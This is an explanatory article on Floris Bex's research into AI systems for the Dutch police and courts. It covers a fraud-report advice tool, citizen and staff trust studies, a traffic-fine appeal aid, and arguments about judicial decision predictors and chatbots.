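During a debate on the 2027 justice budget on 10 November 2026, members of parliament Mathlouti and Struijs (2026) proposed in *Motie van de leden Mathlouti en Struijs over inzicht in de AI-toepassingen* that the government set out which AI applications the police use. They also asked how much time and staff capacity these save, how they improve investigations, and how the police could responsibly expand the successful ones. They described AI as offering great opportunities and did not specifically ask about errors or bias.

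### Citizens' trust in the advice

Esther Nieuwenhuizen, a researcher in public administration, worked with Meijer, Bex and colleagues to study whether explanations make people trust the fraud-report system. They built a mock version and tested it in two representative survey experiments, reported in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025).

The first experiment, with 717 participants, compared explanations of how the system works, explanations of why it gave this advice, and both together. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The second, with 1,005 participants, added instructions on how to get the desired result. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues conclude that every form of explanation strengthens trust, perhaps because people see the government making an effort to explain itself.

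If that is the reason, a poor explanation might work nearly as well as a good one, but early findings from the same research suggest that content matters. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* reports that reasons for the specific advice had a substantial effect, while information about the procedure had only a small one.

ALGOPOL (2021), a Utrecht research project on algorithms in the police, reported in January that the police had applied the findings directly to the system. Nieuwenhuizen rewrote every message that advised people not to file a report, so that each gave a specific reason. For example, the police might have the web shop on record as trustworthy, or the buyer might not have waited long enough for the delivery.

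Before the change, 72% of people who were advised not to file a report filed one anyway. In the experiment, 9.4% of participants who were given specific reasons for the advice did so. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from real users who believed they had lost money. Nieuwenhuizen said the following months would show whether the effect was as large in practice.

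More trust is also not always better. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) is a study of "appropriate" trust, which should depend on how well a system deserves it, in predictive policing, the use of data to forecast crime. Its title quotes the view that no explanation can make up for a biased system. This objection applies less to the fraud-report system, because its rules come from the law and not from past crime data. But the trust experiments do not show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

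Legal safeguards may increase trust less than explanations do. In 2025 Nieuwenhuizen, Trehan and Porumbescu published a survey experiment on institutional transparency and predictive policing in the Netherlands. According to Bex, it showed that new AI legislation, such as the EU's AI Act, does not by itself increase citizens' trust.

### What police staff do with the system

In 2019 Bex expected the system to take over the work of the staff who read and entered every report, freeing them to prepare investigations or raise the alarm about large frauds. Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2024) studied what happened in practice by observing police staff for 45 hours and interviewing twelve people in depth.

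The system helped staff with administration by supplying information in a structured form, including some they had previously had to request separately. It also left them more time for cases that needed careful judgement. But when they assessed whether a report concerned fraud, they ignored the algorithm's advice and relied on their own experience. According to a summary by ALGOPOL (2023), staff did not find the advice relevant to their work.

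Bex takes this as a sign that people want to stay in control. Soares and colleagues see it as a problem, since accurate advice is useless if nobody follows it, and they call for research on how to convince staff to follow an algorithm's advice. Explaining the advice may not be enough. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that police officers trusted AI recommendations that matched their intuition, and that explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers may catch a faulty recommendation, but they may also reject a correct one that contradicts their prejudices.

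### Independence and lost reports

A lab inside the police may not be independent enough to judge police technology. Testerink, Nieuwenhuizen and Bex sign their 2023 article as employees of the lab at the National Police. Bex helped build the fraud-report system and also supervised the research on whether citizens trust it. Working inside the police let the researchers improve a system in daily use, but it also gave them a stake in its success.

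They have nevertheless published unfavourable results, such as the finding that staff ignore the advice. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) reported another in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, based on interviews with people who work with data and algorithms at the Dutch police. The interviewees knew about public values such as privacy, but often distanced themselves from their responsibility for them or played it down. The Dutch Research Council, a public funder, paid for the trust experiments and had no part in carrying them out. Even so, most of this evidence comes from Utrecht researchers with ties to the lab, so an evaluation by outsiders would carry more weight.

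Another risk is that the advice may lead people with a valid case not to report it. Bex generally answers worries about police AI by saying that people have to build a system before they can realistically debate its dangers. He thinks the system should start small and support people without deciding for them. He says the fraud-report system never determines whether somebody committed fraud, because that is ultimately for a judge.

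This answers the fear that a computer will convict someone. It is less convincing about lost reports, because neither a judge nor the police staff who would have overruled the algorithm ever see a case that nobody reports. Testerink, Nieuwenhuizen and Bex acknowledge a similar difficulty with the death-threat filter, which only selects messages for a person to read, but whose selection still influences what that person does.

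People can ignore the system's advice, and at first most did. The explanations were rewritten so that more people would follow it. If they work as well as the experiment suggests, they will spare the police many needless reports, but people will also be more likely to accept wrong advice. To weigh these effects, the police would need to know how many people with a valid case give up after using the system, which neither the survey experiments nor the observations of staff could measure.

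## Tilburg, the courts and the Utrecht chair in AI and law

Bex's work with the police led to a second professorship. According to Bex (2026), in *AI & Recht*, the East Brabant District Court and the Council for the Judiciary, which finances the Dutch courts, had seen that work succeed and wanted AI to support court staff too. The court sponsored a chair at Tilburg University with a grant from the Council. On 1 July 2018 Bex became Professor of Data Science and the Judiciary there, while keeping his post in Utrecht.

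Tilburg University described his task as looking past the hype about big data to establish what it could add to the law. This included asking how law differs from other fields that use AI, such as medicine, and whether it needs different techniques. He would also supervise experiments at the court.

In his 2019 lecture on AI in practice, Bex said AI could help courts search documents, analyse or predict how judges decide, and help staff reach decisions. His example of the last of these was appeals against traffic fines. He expected a system for these appeals to resemble the fraud-report system. It would read the appeal, then either reach a conclusion or ask the driver or the prosecution more questions. He thought it would very probably need legal rules as well as machine learning.

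### An aid for traffic-fine appeals

In the Netherlands the public prosecutor imposes administrative fines for minor offences such as speeding and illegal parking. A driver who disagrees can appeal first to the prosecution and then to a court. According to Bex's *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law*, a single court handles more than 50 of these appeals a week, and paralegals spend about 20 minutes preparing each one for the hearing. That adds up to about 17 hours of preparation a week.

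The courts had no AI applications when the project began, so Bex, Daan Kolkman and Nitin Narayan developed one with a Dutch court. A paralegal uploads the case file as a PDF, and the system performs three functions. Three paralegals tested it extensively:

| Function | How it works | What the paralegals thought |
|---|---|---|
| Case overview | Extracts the case number, offence, fine and deadlines, and checks whether the driver met the deadlines | Very useful, because they no longer had to look these up |
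| Similar cases | Compares the arguments of the driver and the prosecution with those in earlier cases, and lists the closest matches | Useful, because they could search every case in the database |
| Suggested outcome | Predicts whether the appeal will succeed, fail, be inadmissible or lead to a change such as a lower fine | Useless without an explanation |

A text classifier trained on earlier cases suggests the outcome. It uses patterns in the wording, not legal rules, so it cannot give a reason. The paralegals read the arguments in the appeal themselves and formed their own view. The deadline check does apply a rule, and a paralegal can verify the result by comparing two dates.

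The researchers asked whether the search for similar cases could give biased results. The paralegals answered that each of them could normally consult only cases they had handled themselves, so they were already biased towards their own past work. A shared search tool corrects this, but if it misses a certain kind of case, every paralegal who relies on it will miss those cases too.

Bex concludes that court and police staff welcome simple tools that gather and structure information, as long as staff still make the decision, and that they ignore recommendations that come without reasons. A test with three paralegals at one court is a small basis for this conclusion. The test also could not show that reasons would have made the suggestions useful, because the system could not give any. Selten and colleagues studied police officers who did receive explanations, and the explanations had no effect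 on the officers' trust.

### Ignoring the advice but deciding differently

A second account of the project, *Justitia ex machina* (Kolkman, Bex and colleagues, 2024), complicates this conclusion. It draws on interviews, observations, documents and an experiment with users. The team did action research, in which researchers help to develop the thing they study. They compared decisions made by the system alone, by legal experts using it and by legal experts working without it, and found that using the system affected the experts' decisions.

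If the paralegals dismissed the suggested outcome, the other two functions may explain the effect. An overview draws attention to certain facts, and a list of earlier cases makes certain comparisons easy. According to Mr. Online's *Onderzoekers waarschuwen* (2026), Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks of the University of Amsterdam warn that AI can similarly affect what judges notice in a case and consider important, as well as what they decide. Staff could therefore lose some of their discretion, the freedom to judge a case within the limits of the law, even if they never follow a recommendation.

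Kolkman and colleagues conclude that AI works best as support for legal decisions, and that the procedure for traffic fines may reduce some of the risks. One likely safeguard is that the paralegal only prepares the case, which then goes to a court hearing.

Manuella van der Put, the article's fourth author, is a judge. Her 2022 doctoral thesis at Tilburg examined what AI can and cannot do in judicial decision-making, covering both theory and practical implementation. She drew on her own experience and that of fellow judges, whose work the research was meant to support. The people who assessed the traffic-fine system had also helped to create it, as with much of the research on the fraud-report system.

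### Why a prediction is not a reason

During his Tilburg years Bex also argued, with his former supervisor Henry Prakken, that judges should not use predictions like the traffic-fine system's suggested outcome at all. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, examine algorithms that predict how a court will decide a case. There are three main types:

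- Some use information unrelated to the merits. One predicts US Supreme Court decisions from details such as the type of case, its date and the lower court it came from. It is right 70% of the time, but Bex noted in 2019 that clever guessing achieves 67%.
- Some look for patterns in the text. Predictors of this type reach 75 to 80% for the European Court of Human Rights. The traffic-fine system belongs here.
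- Some use legally relevant factors, and have reached 92% on American trade-secret cases. Only these can explain a prediction in legal terms.

Supporters hope that algorithms that predict rulings will make judges more consistent. They argue that if an algorithm is usually right, its prediction shows what a rational colleague would decide, and a judge should deviate from it only in special circumstances.

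Bex and Prakken find two gaps in this argument. First, an algorithm's success on past cases carries over to future ones only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the algorithm was right for the right reasons. Second, even then, its success rate describes a group of cases, while the judge has to decide a single case and knows much more about it.

In an invented example, an algorithm predicts that 100 traffic appeals will fail, and judges reject 85 of them. Eighty are routine, and all of them fail. In the other 20, the driver has a photograph of a speed sign hidden behind a tree, and only five fail. The algorithm is right in 85% of all the cases but only 25% of those with a photograph, so a judge who has seen one would be wrong to rely on the 85%. Any other judge must read the file to find out which kind of case it is, and after that the prediction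 adds nothing.

The prediction would not help the judge write the decision either. The driver wants to know why a hidden sign is no excuse for speeding, and the fact that most other appeals fail does not explain this.

A developer could respond by measuring accuracy separately for appeals about hidden signs. Bex and Prakken reply that somebody would then have to work out which features matter legally, which amounts to building a model of the law. The groups may also be too small for reliable figures. Some algorithms report a probability for each case, but they can give a high probability to a wrong prediction.

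Bex and Prakken also argue that judges need not consult algorithms just because doctors are expected to consult one that recognises skin cancer better than they do. A doctor and a cancer algorithm perform the same task, and examining the cells under a microscope shows which of them was right. A judge decides a case, whereas a predictive algorithm forecasts what the judge will decide. If the judge gets the law wrong, an algorithm that forecast the mistake counts as correct.

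### If following the algorithm meant fewer mistakes

The legal scholar Giovanni Sartor asked them whether it wouldn't be rational for judges to always follow the algorithm if research showed that they made fewer mistakes that way than by studying each case.

In a follow-up article, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken concede that they see no principled reason to reject such an algorithm if the aim is to minimise errors in the long run. They compare this to a bank that uses statistics to decide on loans. The bank wants to limit its total losses, while each customer wants it to consider their own circumstances. They argue that most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case, so using predictors to reduce errors would require a major change in legal thinking.

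Reducing errors is partly a matter of individual justice, because every wrong decision is an injustice to someone. A driver who knew only that the algorithm made fewer mistakes would have good reason to prefer it, but would lose a decision that considers their own circumstances and gives reasons they can contest. The duty to give reasons is therefore a stronger objection to a more accurate algorithm than the argument about probability is.

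It would also be hard to show that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes. Past decisions include legal errors, so agreeing with them does not prove that an algorithm is correct. If every judge followed the algorithm, its accuracy would rise to 100% however good or bad its predictions were. If judges instead treated a prediction as one consideration among several, the reduction in errors might disappear.

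A court could use a predictor more modestly by showing judges its prediction only after they have reached a provisional decision. A mismatch would prompt them to reread the file. The prediction would not have to serve as a reason for the decision, although judges might still feel pressure to agree with it. Bex and Prakken themselves accept that predictors may help to reveal bias across a series of cases.

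They conclude that only the explanation of a prediction can help a judge in an individual case, and that the judge should assess its content like that of a law journal article. Accuracy scores do not measure the quality of these explanations. Legal experts would have to rate them, and experiments with real decision-makers would be needed to test whether they lead to better decisions.

### The presidential address

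Bex also discussed tests with real users in his presidential address to the International Conference on AI and Law in Braga, Portugal, on 22 June 2023. The text, *AI, Law and beyond*, appeared online in 2024 and in a journal volume in 2025. In it, Bex argued that the field was caught in an "algorithmic drama" between optimists and pessimists. He proposed that researchers combine machine learning with explicit legal knowledge, evaluate their systems in practice, and work with disciplines beyond computer science and law.

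Computer scientists and lawyers would build systems and determine what the law requires of them. Researchers in public administration would test how people respond, and philosophers and media scholars would question the builders' assumptions. Police officers, judges and other practitioners would help develop and evaluate the systems.

A police camera system that detects drivers holding a phone shows why this matters. To protect privacy, the system stored only the images it had flagged, showed only the driver's side of the car, and left the final judgement to an officer. Researchers who studied it in use found that unsure officers photographed the screen with their own phones and sent the picture to a colleague, which undermined the privacy protections. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this. The system also had trouble seeing through the sun-blocking film on many new windscreens,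 so drivers of older cars were more likely to be caught.

Such studies were rare. Only one of the five papers on innovative applications at the 2023 conference evaluated a working system with its actual users. Bex acknowledged that such evaluations are difficult because professionals have little time and much of the work of making a system usable is of no interest to academic journals. He suggested testing with students instead, but his own examples show the limits of this, since citizens and police dispatchers responded differently to explanations.

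### A chair in two departments

Bex's current post puts part of this proposal into practice. Since 1 March 2025 he has divided his time at Utrecht between the Department of Information and Computing Sciences and the School of Law. He teaches in both and told Utrecht University that he wanted to act as a "translator" between them. He is the university's second professor of AI and law, after Prakken, and has given up the Tilburg chair.

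The main claims of Bex's inaugural lecture on 20 March 2026 were that researchers should combine the old AI of logic and rules with the new AI of machine learning, that computer scientists and lawyers should take each other's disciplines seriously, and that both groups should test their ideas in practice.

On the second claim, he rejects the view that law is merely an exchange of opinions. Classical logic has no room for contradictions, but lawyers weigh conflicting arguments in a structured way, as in argumentation logic. He also objects to treating law as a list of simple technical requirements. For example, the law requires understandable explanations of decisions made with AI, but even computer scientists find modern systems hard to explain. Kätliin Lember, a legal researcher in his group, therefore studies what transparency means in administrative law. Roos Scheffers, a cognitive scientist,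 tests whether the group's argumentation logics match how people reason, which Bex's case for explanations based on arguments partly depends on.

Bex supports the third claim mainly with his work with the police and the courts. He says it shows that people can build responsible AI without being Google or OpenAI, and can set limits on it without waiting for the European Commission. Utrecht University quotes him as saying that "the real test for both AI and the law" is whether it works in the real world. However, the systems he cites perform narrow tasks, and the fraud-report system works in an area where the rules are known and fairly stable, whereas chatbots answer questions about any area of law.

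### Generative AI and legal reasons

Bex defends the old logic partly by pointing to the weaknesses of chatbots. In March 2025 he said that language models were "not very good at logical reasoning, or applying specific laws". In the 2026 lecture he described a buyer who asks ChatGPT whether to report an online seller for fraud. The answer sounds like legal advice, but Bex says the program does not weigh legal arguments and only predicts the most likely answer. It may therefore cite court decisions that do not exist, or rely on American law.

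The 2025 remark is out of date as a general statement about logical reasoning. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Models have become much stronger at mathematics since. Another Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof, writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The phrase "only predicts" describes how a model produces text and does not settle whether that text contains sound reasoning.

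Chatbots that do well in mathematics may still apply the law badly. A legal decision also depends on disputed facts and vague terms, and no program can check all of it the way Lean checks a proof. In his position paper, Bex cited evidence on legal reasoning from 2023, when GPT-4 passed the US bar exam but language models applied statutes poorly in other tests. Models have improved greatly since then, so those tests are weak evidence of how well a chatbot would apply Dutch fraud law in late 2026.

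Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, observes that AI already presents facts, summarises evidence and states the law like a judge, and asks whether we should let it judge us. Bex's demand for traceable, legally grounded reasons applies even if chatbots reason well. If a chatbot decided every traffic appeal correctly, a driver who lost would still need to know which rule it applied and which facts it assumed in order to contest the decision.

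Chatbots differ from the predictors that Bex and Prakken criticised in their 2021 article because they supply legal arguments along with an outcome. By the article's standard, a judge could use such an argument if its sources are real and its reasoning is sound, however the model produced it. This standard is more permissive than the one in Bex's 2026 lecture, where he says that an AI's answers rest on arguments only if it knows the law and understands the logic of legal argument.

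The stricter view makes more sense for members of the public, who often can't check a legal argument themselves. The fraud-report system gives them the rules and facts it derived its advice from. A chatbot can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

AlphaProof also offers some support for combining old and new AI, since it pairs a language model with formal verification in Lean. To do something similar in law, researchers would have to write the relevant law as rules with exceptions, and people would still have to judge whether the facts of a case satisfy them. Bex's group has written such rules for online trade fraud.
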